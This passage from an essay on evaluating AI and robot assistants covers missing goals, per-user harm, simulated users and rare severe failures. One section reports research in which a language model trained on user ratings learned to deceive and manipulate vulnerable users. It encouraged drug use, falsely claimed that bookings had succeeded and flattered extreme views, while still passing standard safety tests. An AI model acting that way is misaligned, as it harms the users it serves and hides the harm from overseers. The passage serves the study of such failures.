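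Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) showed this with a simulated robot arm in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*. When the arm took an efficient path to a goal the assistant didn't know, the assistant's belief in one of the known goals quickly went to 1. If its share of control had depended on that belief, the user would have had no control left. Their method, CASA, estimates how well each known goal explains the movements in absolute terms, and hands control back to the user if none explains them well.

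In a study of CASA, 11 people performed tasks involving a known goal, an unknown goal and an unknown skill, pouring from a cup. On the known goal, CASA did about as well as ordinary assistance and better than no assistance. On the two unknown tasks, participants made significantly smaller errors and pressed fewer keys with CASA than with ordinary assistance, and their results were close to those without assistance. But ordinary assistance produced the smoothest, most efficient movements on the pouring task, apparently because it pulled users to the wrong place and stopped them from pouring.

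Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, compared assistance with direct control in a study of 18 people. When the assistant had a complete list of objects, participants needed significantly less joystick input than they did alone. In another task, the target stood behind and between two other objects, and the assistant's list contained only those two. The robot kept switching between them while the user tried to reach the target. Participants did significantly better alone, and their frustration averaged 5.28 out of 7 with the assistant and 1.61 without it. None preferred the assistant for this task.

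A third condition in the same study comes close to the rerun that separates a missing goal from a wrong guess. It kept the method of inferring goals and sharing control but used a camera on the robot's hand to find the objects, which put the target back among the candidates. Participants were significantly faster and used less input than with the incomplete list, so the missing goal was the main problem. But the researchers designed this task to be easy to do by hand and confusing for the assistant, so the result doesn't show how much harm a typical missing goal would do.

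Results for CASA itself conflict. In *SARI*, Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022) had ten people drop a lemon into a pan, pour soup into the pan and stir it, and tested each of the last two tasks before the robot had learned it. People were significantly slower on these unknown tasks with CASA than alone, and CASA's confidence stayed close to the maximum the researchers allowed. Their own method, SARI, had much lower confidence and returned control to the person.

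One possible explanation is that the unknown tasks resembled the known ones. Dropping a lemon and pouring soup both begin with picking up an object and moving it to the middle of the pan. If so, "unknown goals" is too broad a category, and evaluators should also record how similar each unknown goal is to the nearest known one.

In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short (2024) tested an extreme case in which every goal in the assistant's set was wrong. Thirty people steered a robot arm to pick up either of two cups of sweets, while the assistant pulled towards three arbitrary points around them. With control split equally, they succeeded in 42 of their first 120 attempts. Everyone succeeded at least once over eight attempts, and success rates rose slightly with practice.

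There was no unassisted condition, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 78 failures were due to the assistant's interference and how many to the difficulty of the task. The 16 people who did worst in their first four attempts moved on to an easier setting and then succeeded in 61 of 64 attempts. But that setting both gave them more control and halved the robot's speed, so their improvement doesn't show which of the two caused the earlier failures.

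### Assistants without a fixed list of goals

Newer assistants generate their candidate goals during the episode. *CASPER* (2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to infer what the user wants from snippets of their control input. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose goals, such as opening the oven, from a description of the scene. The assistant keeps a probability for each goal and updates it by comparing the user's joystick movements with the help it would give for that goal. Once a probability exceeds 0.8, the assistant contributes 10% of the movement. If the user's movements match none of the proposed goals, the user gets full control.

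Fu and colleagues tested this with 12 people. In a scene for which the robot had no prepared skills, success within 90 seconds reached 100% by the third attempt with the new method. A rival method built on a pre-trained robot policy succeeded about 67% of the time. People steering without any assistance had similar success rates and completion times to those using the new method, but spent more time steering. Participants repeated this scene only with the new method, so some of the improvement over three attempts may come from their own practice.

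*CASPER* reports better task performance with its assistant than with direct control, but in tests by Fu and colleagues the assistant often predicted the wrong task and users had to override it. As with CASA, the results on one set of tasks didn't carry over to another.

Generating goals does not remove the problem of rare ones. Fu and colleagues ask the language model for many proposals and sort them into groups with the same action and object. They stop once the estimated coverage,

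$$\widehat C=1-\frac{f_1}{n}$$

reaches 0.95, where $n$ is the number of proposals and $f_1$ is the number of groups with exactly one. This estimates the chance that the next proposal will fall into an existing group. In practice, the procedure then discards goals that the model proposed only once. A user with an unusual goal may therefore still find it missing, especially if the model considers it less likely than real users do.

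Adding goals can also make the existing ones harder to recognise. Jonnavittula and colleagues taught SARI up to eight kitchen skills, such as opening a drawer or stabbing a piece of fruit. Regret rose with the number of skills, and the researchers suggest this was partly because different skills involved similar positions. In simple reaching tasks, error stayed roughly constant up to 20 goals. An evaluator who adds a missing goal should therefore retest the old ones.

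### Grouping goals that are too many to list

Nobody can report a result for every possible house in the Minecraft benchmark. Evaluators can instead group goals by features that are likely to matter to the assistant:

- Structure: for a robot, the action and the object make a natural group, such as opening doors or pouring liquids. Houses could be grouped by number of storeys or by materials.
- Size: larger houses need more work and give the assistant more time to infer the plan. A baseline for each size separates these effects.
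- Rarity in training: a goal's rarity could be the number of training examples or, for a new house, its edit distance from the nearest training house.

Jonnavittula and colleagues tested people on new tasks after SARI had learned from three repetitions and again after six. After six, people opening a drawer spent a significantly smaller share of the time steering than they did without assistance. A mean over common and rare tasks would hide how much of the benefit depends on repetition.

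The coverage formula can also be used to check whether the groups include most of what users want. Suppose an evaluator collects 200 requests from real users, sorts them by action and object, and finds 30 groups with only one request. Estimated coverage is 85%, so the next request has about a 15% chance of belonging to a group the evaluator has not seen. The requests have to come from users, because with requests proposed by a language model, the evaluator would only be measuring coverage of the model's guesses.

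Dividing goals into finer groups leaves fewer episodes in each. Three sizes, four structures and three levels of rarity make 36 groups, so 1,000 episodes provide about 28 for each. If results vary between houses with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, as one reading of the Minecraft results suggests, the 95% interval around each group's mean is about 10 points either way. Broader groups have more precise means but can hide failures as the overall mean does. Evaluators should choose the groups before looking at the results, because with enough possible groupings, some will show large differences by chance.

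### Labelling goals that nobody observed

Outside simulation, evaluators often don't know which goal the user had. The simplest solution is to assign one. The label is then reliable as long as the participant understood and followed the instructions, but the evaluator's choice of goals replaces the users' own. Assigned goals are also likely to be clearer and more stable than everyday ones, because a real user may start with a vague aim or change their mind halfway through. Zurek and colleagues even showed participants an example of the intended movement before each task.

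Evaluators can instead let users choose their own goals and ask about them afterwards. But users may describe what they ended up doing rather than what they first wanted, particularly if the assistant steered them somewhere else. People who gave up may not answer, which would remove failures from the results. Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by asking each user to record their goal before the episode and hiding it from the assistant. However, putting the goal into words may make people pursue it more directly, which makes the assistant's job easier.

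Another way to identify the goal is to infer it from the user's behaviour. This scales to any number of episodes, but the assistant changes the behaviour. In a separate experiment by Aronson and Short, 24 people played a game of popping moving bubbles with no help, with shared control, and with the program in full control of the movement. Their key presses differed significantly between the three conditions. When the program had full control, ten people said they pressed keys more or less at random. A model that treats each key press as a sign of what the user wants would draw the wrong conclusions from those presses.

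The bias is worst if the model that chose the assistance also labels the goals. Suppose 90 users want object 1 and 10 want object 2. The assistant helps everyone in the first group but mistakes eight people in the second for object-1 users and takes them to object 1. If it then labels the episodes, all eight get the label "object 1":

| How the evaluator labels and scores episodes | Success, goal 1 | Success, goal 2 | Overall |
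|---|---|---|---|
| True goals | 90 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 92% |
| Assistant's labels, users report success | 90 of 98 | 2 of 2 | 92% |
| Assistant's labels, success means reaching the labelled goal | 98 of 98 | 2 of 2 | 100% |

Grouping results by the assistant's labels makes the goal with an 80% failure rate appear to have no failures. If users report success, the failures still count in the total, but against the wrong goal. If success means reaching the labelled goal, the failures disappear from the total too.

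A separate labelling model helps only if it has evidence besides the robot's path, which ends at object 1 in those eight episodes. The assistant's beliefs can also be poor labels even when its help is good. Farhadi and colleagues train their system's goal-inference component partly on how well the task turns out, and that training signal doesn't reward distinguishing between two goals that need the same help.

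To measure the bias, evaluators can run some episodes with assigned or privately recorded goals and compare those goals with the inferred labels. They should calculate the error rate separately for successful and failed episodes, because a low overall rate can hide errors concentrated in the failed ones. In the example, only 8% of the labels are wrong, but they include the label of every failed episode.

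## Results broken down by user

Two people with the same goal can get very different results from the same assistant. A robot that slows down near obstacles helps a driver who often hits them and delays one who never does.

The *per-user effect* is a user's mean result with the assistant minus the same user's mean result alone on the same goals:

$$d_u=J_u^{\text{with}}-J_u^{\text{alone}}$$

The *fraction harmed* is the share of users whose $d_u$ is negative. An average gain of 10 points could mean that 80% of users gained 20 points while the other 20% lost 30.

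### Bounds from separate groups

Suppose an evaluator randomly divides users into two groups. One group attempts a task alone, and 60% succeed. The other group has the assistant, and 80% succeed. Nobody attempts the task both ways, so the evaluator doesn't know how any user would have done in the other group. Two very different populations fit these results:

| Alone | With assistant | Population with fewest harmed | Population with most harmed |
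|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 60% | 40% |
| Succeeds | Fails | 0% | 20% |
| Fails | Succeeds | 20% | 40% |
| Fails | Fails | 20% | 0% |

The fraction harmed can't exceed 20%, because only 20% of users fail with the assistant. A larger study would give more precise estimates of the two success rates, but the fraction harmed could still be anywhere from 0% to 20%.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the tightest possible bounds for the general case. If $p_0$ is the success rate alone, $p_1$ the success rate with help and $F$ the fraction harmed, then

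$$\max(0,\,p_0-p_1)\le F\le\min(p_0,\,1-p_1)$$

If half the users succeed in the group with help and half succeed in the group without it, the average effect of help is zero, but help could still make anywhere from none to half of users worse off.

Information collected about users before the test can narrow the range. The evaluator applies the bounds to each kind of user separately and then averages them. Suppose half the users are experts, who always succeed alone and succeed 90% of the time with help. The other half are novices, who succeed 20% of the time alone and 70% with help. The overall success rates are still 60% alone and 80% with help. Exactly 10% of experts are harmed, since all of them would have succeeded alone. Among novices the fraction is between 0% and 20%, so the overall fraction is between 5% and 15%. Kallus proved that the data determine the fraction exactly only in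 cases like the experts', where all users of one kind get the same result as each other alone, or all get the same result as each other with help.

Kallus applied the method to a French experiment on counselling for unemployed people. A switch from private to public counselling would slightly increase the average chance of finding work within six months. The overall rates are compatible with nobody being worse off. But once Kallus accounted for people's characteristics, the lower bound on the share made worse off and its confidence limit were above zero, so the switch must leave some people without a job they would otherwise have found. The method can't identify those people, but Kallus suggests starting with the groups whose average effect is negative.

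A version of this also applies to numerical scores such as return. Suppose 15% of users score below 20 with the assistant, and only 5% score 20 or less without it. Then at least 10% of users must be worse off with the assistant, even if the mean score is much higher with it.

### The same user with and without help

A simulated user can attempt the same task twice from the same starting point, once alone and once with the assistant. Designers of simulated benchmarks could therefore count the individual houses or users for which results are worse with the assistant. They would need few extra runs, because they already test the user alone.

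Real people can also attempt a task both alone and with help, but their results depend partly on luck. Suppose every user has a 60% chance of success alone and an 80% chance with help, so nobody has a negative $d_u$. If each user makes one attempt alone and one with help, and the attempts are independent, 12% will succeed alone and fail with help (0.6 × 0.2). It would be wrong to count these users as harmed, because help raised each user's chance of success.

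Repeated attempts reduce this error slowly. After ten attempts alone and ten with help, about 11% of these users would still have more successes alone. After 30 of each, the share would be about 3%.

Practice also distorts comparisons for individual users, because each person has had more practice by the second condition. Varying the order of conditions between users, as in the AssistanceZero human study, roughly cancels this effect in the group mean but not in one person's results. Switching each person back and forth between the conditions several times spreads the practice more evenly.

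### Simulated pilots

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested an assistant for Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The assistant, or copilot, can't see the flags and has to work out the landing site from the pilot's controls. The researchers simulated pilots with different weaknesses:

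- The laggy pilot flies well but repeats its previous action 85% of the time.
- The noisy pilot flies well but takes a random action 30% of the time.
- The sensor pilot steers sideways towards the landing site but ignores gravity and never fires the main engine.

| Pilot | Return alone | Return with copilot | Landings alone (%) | Landings with copilot (%) | Crashes alone (%) | Crashes with copilot (%) |
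|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | −479 | −82 | 0 | 6 | 100 | 65 |
| Laggy | −133 | 8 | 15 | 28.7 | 75 | 18.6 |
| Noisy | −72 | −28 | 15 | 24 | 70 | 16 |

Mean return across the three pilots rises by 194 points. The sensor pilot accounts for 68% of that increase, although it still fails to land in 94% of episodes. Each pilot had its own copilot, with its own setting for how readily the copilot would overrule the pilot, so a single copilot for all users may do worse.

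Reddy and colleagues therefore tested copilots with pilots they hadn't trained with. The figures are the percentage of successful landings in 100 episodes:

| Copilot trained with | Sensor pilot | Laggy pilot | Noisy pilot | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pilot | 2 | 29 | 4 | 11.7 |
| Sensor pilot | 46 | 31 | 23 | 33.3 |
| Laggy pilot | 0 | 31 | 23 | 18.0 |
| Noisy pilot | 10 | 38 | 21 | 23.0 |

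Testing only with the laggy pilot would show no difference between the copilot trained with the sensor pilot and the one trained with the laggy pilot. With the sensor pilot, the first lands 46% of the time and the second never does. The copilot trained with no pilot may do harm, because the noisy pilot lands 4% of the time with it and 15% of the time alone. That comparison is uncertain because the two figures come from different tests, which probably used different settings. The sensor pilot's success rate with its own copilot was only 6% in the first test, compared with 46% in the second.

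Laidlaw and colleagues report Minecraft results for eight human models. Each model needs its own unassisted baseline, because completing 80% of the house would be a gain for the imitation model but a loss for piKL.

McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, tried to prevent this kind of loss. They started with a copilot that adjusts every action towards what an expert might do. IDA, their own method, uses the copilot's action only if it is better than the pilot's for every possible goal. These are the landing rates in their version of Lunar Lander:

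| Pilot | Alone (%) | Ordinary copilot (%) | IDA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100 | 93.3 | 100 |
| Laggy | 61 | 92 | 100 |
| Noisy | 21 | 75 | 83 |
| Mean | 60.7 | 86.8 | 94.3 |

The ordinary copilot raises the mean by 26 points but makes the expert worse. In a second game, where the pilot moves a robot arm to targets, it reduces all three pilots to zero hits.

To compare the two actions, IDA uses $Q^{\pi_e}$, the expected return if an expert took control immediately after the action. It calculates

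$$A=\frac{1}{G}\int\operatorname{sign}\!\left(Q^{\pi_e}(\tilde s,a_c\mid g)-Q^{\pi_e}(\tilde s,a_p\mid g)\right)dg$$

where $\tilde s$ is the state without the goal, $a_c$ and $a_p$ are the copilot's and the pilot's actions, and $G$ is the size of the set of goals $g$. The copilot intervenes only if $A=1$. If its action is better for 99% of goals and worse for the rest, $A$ is 0.98 and the pilot stays in control. Rare goals therefore have a veto, whereas an assistant that maximises expected return could ignore them.

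McMahan and colleagues proved two lower bounds on expected return with IDA. It does at least as well as the pilot alone when the pilot is near-optimal, and at least as well as the copilot when the pilot's actions are close to the worst possible. Most real users are somewhere in between, and the theorem gives no bound for them. Because the bounds apply to expected return, individual episodes can still go worse with IDA.

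IDA also uses an expert's values, so it could prefer an action that is better for an expert but worse for the actual user. For example, an expert might be able to finish a fast, steep approach that would end in a crash for someone with slow reactions.

The method also depends on the set of goals. When IDA had to guess where targets might appear in the robot-arm game, the expert's hit rate fell from 18.8 to 18.0 a minute. The paper gives no error margins for these figures, so the fall may be due to chance.

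### Differences between real users

Reddy and colleagues also tested 12 people, who each played 30 episodes alone and 30 with a copilot. They first trained the copilot without a pilot and then adjusted it using data from each person. Every participant landed more often and crashed less often with the copilot, which is much stronger evidence that it helps individual users than a higher group mean would be. Still, if 10% of all users were harmed, a random sample of 12 would include none of them 28% of the time.

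McMahan and colleagues had eight people fly 90 episodes with each method, but report only group averages. Mean success was 14.0% alone, 68.2% with the ordinary copilot and 91.7% with IDA. They compared IDA with flying alone using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired results, and found $p<0.01$. With eight pairs, a two-sided test can reach that level only if all eight differences have the same sign. So if they used one pair of results for each participant, everyone must have landed more often with IDA than alone.

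Help can improve one measure for everyone and still leave some people worse off overall. In *Modeling User Expertise for Choosing Levels of Shared Autonomy*, Milliken and Hollinger (2017) asked 14 people to steer a simulated robot around obstacles. Over 30 practice maps, a program estimated each person's skill from how many obstacles they hit, and the researchers used these estimates to classify four people as beginners and ten as experts. Everyone then drove five more maps twice, once with the most help and once with the least. Half had the most help first.

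| | Obstacles avoided with most help | Extra time (seconds) | Extra time per obstacle avoided (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 3.50 | 7.45 | 2.1 |
| Experts | 0.70 | 7.88 | 11.3 |
| Everyone | 1.50 | 7.76 | 5.2 |

If avoiding an obstacle is worth six seconds, the setting with the most help produces a mean benefit equivalent to 1.2 seconds per person. Beginners gain 13.6 seconds on average, while experts, who make up most of the sample, lose 3.7. The size of this difference is very uncertain because there were only four beginners. The study also had no unassisted condition, since even the setting with the least help slowed the robot near obstacles.

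Results for each group can still hide individual losses. The ten experts' collisions fell by a mean of 0.70, with a standard deviation of 1.49. Those figures would fit if one expert avoided four collisions, another avoided three and the other eight saw no change. They would also fit if two experts had one more collision each, four saw no change and the other four avoided three, three, two and one. Milliken and Hollinger tested every person in both conditions, so they could have reported the fraction harmed.

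User ratings can also disagree with performance. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) compared two ways of helping people pick up objects with a robot arm. The blend method doesn't help until it can predict with confidence which object the user wants. The policy method helps from the start, with movements that are useful for several objects.

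The ten participants were significantly faster with the policy method and moved the joystick less. But they felt less in control, and on average they rated their desire to use it 4.1 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for the blend method, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. Preferences were divided. Some who liked the policy method let the robot do most of the work and only corrected it. Those who preferred the blend method often steered against the policy method's movements, even though they finished sooner with that method.

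The policy method was better when measured by time, but it left some people less satisfied. The result may also depend on the task. In a harder test, where people used a robot to pick up food with a fork, Javdani and colleagues found that participants preferred the policy method.

Excluding failures can also hide users whom a system serves badly. In the grasping test, participants repeated any attempt that failed, and the researchers discarded the first result. In the feeding test, they excluded one of the 23 participants, who hadn't understood the instructions and couldn't complete the tasks. Both decisions are reasonable for comparing completion times, but someone who can't use a system at all is important evidence about the fraction harmed.

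### Harm to a small group of users

An assistant can also learn to treat some users badly while treating the rest well. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They call users *gameable* if harmful behaviour can lead them to give a good rating.

In most of the experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, played both the assistant and the simulated user. As the user, it rated the assistant's answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down. They trained the assistant to produce more answers like the first group and fewer like the second, then repeated the process with the updated assistant.

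At first, all users were gameable. The assistant learned to encourage drug use and theft in therapy-like conversations. When a booking failed, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of making one. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks of harmful choices and to agree with extreme political views.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then mixed gameable users, whose profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, with users described as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to behave harmfully towards them and appropriately towards the vast majority of the others.

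The assistant could also use less obvious clues. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of both kinds of user, it learned to target people whose profiles suggested they liked red, but not those who liked blue. In another version, both kinds of user began with identical information, so the assistant could distinguish them only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

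An assistant that can't identify a rare goal may fail the people who have it, so learning about the user usually helps. But learning which users are gameable can give the assistant a reason to harm them. When they are rare and it can't identify them, it has little reason to do so, because the same behaviour would earn bad ratings from everyone else. If 2% of users are gameable and all users look alike to the assistant, harmful behaviour increases the mean rating only if a gameable user's rating rises by more than 49 times as much as another user's falls. If the assistant can tell them apart, it can limit the behaviour to gameable users, and any increase in their ratings raises the mean.

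A group that makes up 2% of users has very little effect on a mean. Suppose an independent judge scores answers from 1 to 10 for how much they help the user. If the average score fell from 8 to 1 for the 2% of users who are gameable and stayed at 8 for everyone else, the overall mean would fall only to 7.86. An improvement of 0.15 points for the other 98% would more than offset that fall. Even without the improvement, the fall of 0.14 could easily be due to chance, because if individual scores have a standard deviation of 2, a comparison of 1,000 answers from each of two assistants has a standard error of about 0.09.

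If harmful answers raised gameable users' own ratings from 5 to 9, the mean rating would rise by 0.08 despite the harm. Breaking the ratings down by user would be even more misleading, because gameable users would appear to benefit most. The breakdown has to use a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the user's approval.

Williams and colleagues found that the assistant trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the scores of assistants trained on user ratings, but did little to reduce their harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. A small study with real people could easily miss the problem too. About 72% of random samples of 16 people, the number in the AssistanceZero human study, would include nobody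 from a group that makes up 2% of users.

The experiment had no real users, and the researchers decided how gameable users would react. It is therefore evidence that training on ratings can produce selective harm if such users exist, but it doesn't show how common they are. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead real people about whether answers are correct. Those people were evaluators rather than users seeking help, and the stakes were lower.

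### How well simulated users represent real ones

The two parts of the IDA study allow a rough comparison between simulated and real pilots. Flying alone, real people landed 14% of the time, compared with 21% for the noisy simulated pilot and 61% for the laggy one. IDA raised the real pilots' landing rate by about 78 percentage points, more than it did for either simulated pilot. The simulations correctly predicted that IDA would help but underestimated how much these people needed it.

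Tests with simulated users can overstate how well language-model assistants serve real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 real users with 31 language-model simulators on τ-bench, which tests assistants that carry out tasks for a user. Assistants succeeded more often with simulated users than with real ones. The simulated users gave uniformly positive feedback, while real users expressed dissatisfaction. The benchmark's automatic scores were also not clearly related to the quality that people perceived.

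Less evidence is available about individual user types. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes that direct comparisons of simulated and real users in interactive tests were still scarce. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites earlier findings that tests with simulated users obscure differences between demographic groups. A benchmark that reports results for each group could therefore still miss real differences if a language model plays all the users.

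One possible cause is that simulators don't stay in character. The same paper notes that language models often fail to keep to the goal or profile in their instructions. Suppose an assistant lowers novices' scores by 20 points and raises experts' scores by 10. If the simulator behaves like an expert in 30% of the episodes where it should act like a novice, the measured drop for novices is only 11 points.

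Simulated users may also be too similar to one another. Suppose an assistant improves results by 10 points on average for both real and simulated users, and the per-user effects are normally distributed in both groups. If the standard deviation is 15 points among real users, the assistant harms about 25% of them. If it is only 5 points among simulated users, the benchmark will show about 2% harmed, even though its mean is correct.

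## Counting rare severe failures

Results for a single goal or user are still averages over episodes. If a robot arm serves someone well 999 times and then spills boiling water on them, the mean return for that person barely changes. Evaluators therefore have to count such events separately from the return.

### What counts as severe

A *severe failure* is an episode outcome that the evaluator has defined in advance as unacceptable, whatever its return. A low score doesn't always indicate one. Suppose a robot arm earns 100 points for bringing the user a cup, loses one point per second, and loses 60 points if it hits the user. A harmless delivery that takes 70 seconds scores 30, and so does a 10-second delivery with a collision.

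*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. One fails by misnaming folders or misplacing files, which takes seconds to correct. The other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

Severity depends partly on whether the user can notice and undo the error. A sighted person who is told that a crossing is clear can look before stepping off the kerb, but a blind person may have no quick way to check. Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reviewed 417 publications on assistance for blind and visually impaired people and extracted 778 tasks. They argue that most AI agents are built on the assumption that users can spot mistakes and easily recover from them. That assumption fails if the user can't see the error and it causes an injury or a wrong dose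 of medicine.

They propose that designers list unacceptable failures before deployment and concentrate testing on them. For a navigation assistant, one such failure is decisively telling the user to cross when the assistant can't reliably assess its location, the kerb or nearby obstacles. The evaluator then reports the rate of unsafe instructions instead of path length and travel time. For an assistant that reads medicine labels, an unacceptable failure is confidently stating a dose that the image doesn't support.

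Under these definitions, an unsafe instruction counts even if no car was coming. This gives evaluators more events to count than accidents would, and the count doesn't depend on luck. However, someone has to judge whether the assistant had enough evidence, and Hu and colleagues have not yet tested their framework in use.

Evaluators should define a severe failure before they see any results, because afterwards it is tempting to reclassify a collision as a light touch. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark plan for agents that operate through network interfaces, pre-registers damage as a yes-or-no outcome and reports the amount of damage separately.

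A single category may be too coarse. Aviation certification sorts hazards into minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic, and sets a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues use three levels for AI agents, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and calculate a safety score as

$$1-P(\text{violation})\times\mathbb E[\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}]$$

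An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks gets a safety score of 0.99, and so does an agent with high-severity violations in 1%. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would obscure rare disasters, but their safety score is also an average and obscures them too. Their separate counts for each severity level avoid this problem.

### Why the mean doesn't reveal them

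Suppose a severe failure costs 100 points and happens once in 1,000 episodes. It lowers the mean return by 0.1. If returns have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error of the mean over 1,000 episodes is

$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{1000}}\approx0.63$$

which is more than six times the drop. The evaluator would need about 160,000 episodes before 0.1 points amounted to two standard errors. The spread of returns gives no warning either, since the failures raise the standard deviation only from 20 to about 20.2. With the robot arm's scoring, an assistant could make up the loss by being a tenth of a second faster in every episode.

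A larger penalty can make the mean a better measure of what the evaluator cares about, but it doesn't make the failure easier to detect. If the failure subtracts 10,000 points, the expected drop in the mean is 10 points, and the standard error also rises to about 10, because the mean depends heavily on whether the sample includes zero, one or two failures.

Counting works better because a run of 1,000 episodes has a 63% chance of including at least one of these failures, and a single one shows that they can happen. The rate also matters more to users than a drop of 0.1 points suggests. If every episode carries the same risk, someone who uses the assistant once a day has a 31% chance of seeing at least one severe failure within a year.

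### When the count is zero

A count of zero doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If each episode has a probability $p$ of severe failure, independently of the others, the probability of $n$ episodes without one is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

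$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*.

| Episodes without a severe failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

If 1,000 episodes spread evenly over ten goals contain no severe failures, the 95% upper bound on the severe failure rate is about 0.3% overall but about 3% for each goal. For all ten goal bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence, each must rise to about 5%.

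The usual confidence interval formula estimates the standard error from the observed rate, so it gives an interval of zero width when no failures are observed. *ANI-Gamut* therefore uses Wilson or Clopper-Pearson intervals, which still work near zero, and plans a few hundred runs per condition to support a claim that the damage rate is below 1%. The rule of three approximates the one-sided 95% upper bound for zero failures. In 1,000 episodes, the corresponding bound is about 0.47% with one severe failure and about 0.63% with two.

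Small counts are also weak evidence for ranking assistants. Suppose Assistant A has three severe failures in 1,000 episodes and Assistant B has none. If both had the same true rate, A would have all three failures one time in eight. The plan for *ANI-Gamut* is to replay identical faults under each condition, so the evaluator can count the faults that cause damage in only one of them. This makes comparisons more sensitive.

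Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test with no harmful answers should shift someone's beliefs about a model. Suppose the model's rate of harmful answers is either 0.1% or 0.05%. A clean run of 520 prompts hardly changes the odds of the higher rate, multiplying them by 0.77. If the rate is instead either 1% or 0.5%, the same clean run makes the odds of the higher rate about 14 times smaller. Even one harmful answer would favour the lower rate in that case, because a model with a 1% rate would give about five. So a benchmark of ordinary size can provide good evidence about fairly common failures but almost none about very rare ones.

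### Episodes that share a user

These bounds assume that episodes are independent and represent the conditions of real use. In most tests with people, the episodes are not independent because each person contributes several.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give a formula for repeated attempts at the same tasks, and it works equally well for repeated episodes with the same users. If $M$ users each complete $N$ episodes and user $i$ has a success probability of $\rho_i$, the variance of the overall success rate is

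$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{\tau^2}{M}+\frac{\mathbb E[\rho_i(1-\rho_i)]}{MN}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of $\rho_i$ between users. More episodes per user shrink only the second term.

Suppose 20 users complete 50 episodes each. If the assistant fails each user in 10% of episodes, the standard error of the success rate is about 0.9 percentage points. If it always fails 10% of users and never fails the rest, the standard error is 6.7 points, and it would still be 6.7 points with 5,000 episodes per user.

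The effect is larger still when a run has no failures. If the assistant always fails one user in ten, a random sample of 20 people includes none of those users 12% of the time. The evaluator would then record 1,000 episodes without a failure and might claim an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. Because these failures depend on the user, the evaluator should calculate the bound from the 20 users instead, which gives about 14%.

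Repeated runs of the same task can have the same effect. In one of their two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues ran 26 customer-service tasks five times each. For an agent with no severe violations in those 130 episodes, the upper bound on the severe violation rate would be 2.3% if the episodes were independent, but about 11% if each task either always or never led to a violation.

Simulation makes it easy to run many episodes, but 30,000 episodes without a failure provide little evidence about users who behave differently from the one simulated human used in them. Milletarì and Kundu likewise argue that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Testers who search for failures may find them sooner, but the failure rate in their episodes is not an estimate of how often ordinary users will encounter a failure.

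### Kinds of failure that nobody defined

A count also misses any kind of failure the evaluator didn't think to include. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes an upper bound on the probability that a session involves a kind of failure not yet found in testing. The bound stays valid however often the evaluator checks it, so testing can stop as soon as the bound is low enough. The bound from the rule of three isn't guaranteed to be valid if the evaluator uses the results to decide when to stop.

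The researchers tested their bound on 4,961 sessions from the SWE-Chat dataset, which they had already sorted by kind of failure. They simulated 1,000 evaluations, each with 3,000 randomly drawn sessions. Because they knew the kind of failure in every session, they could compare the bound with the true probability at each step.

The coverage formula for goals also gives a rough estimate of the chance of seeing a new kind of failure. If six kinds of failure each appeared exactly once in 1,000 episodes, the chance that the next episode contains a new kind is about 0.6%. This estimate works only if reviewers examine whole episodes for anything that went wrong, because reviewers who check a fixed list will never record a new kind.

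### Scattered and concentrated failures

Two assistants with the same failure rate can distribute their failures very differently. Suppose one assistant fails every user 10% of the time, so its failures are scattered. The other always fails 10% of users and never fails the rest, so its failures are concentrated. Each randomly chosen user completes eight episodes:

| | Scattered | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
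| Mean success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Users with eight successes | 43% | 90% |
| Users with at least one failure | 57% | 10% |
| Users with eight failures | almost none | 10% |

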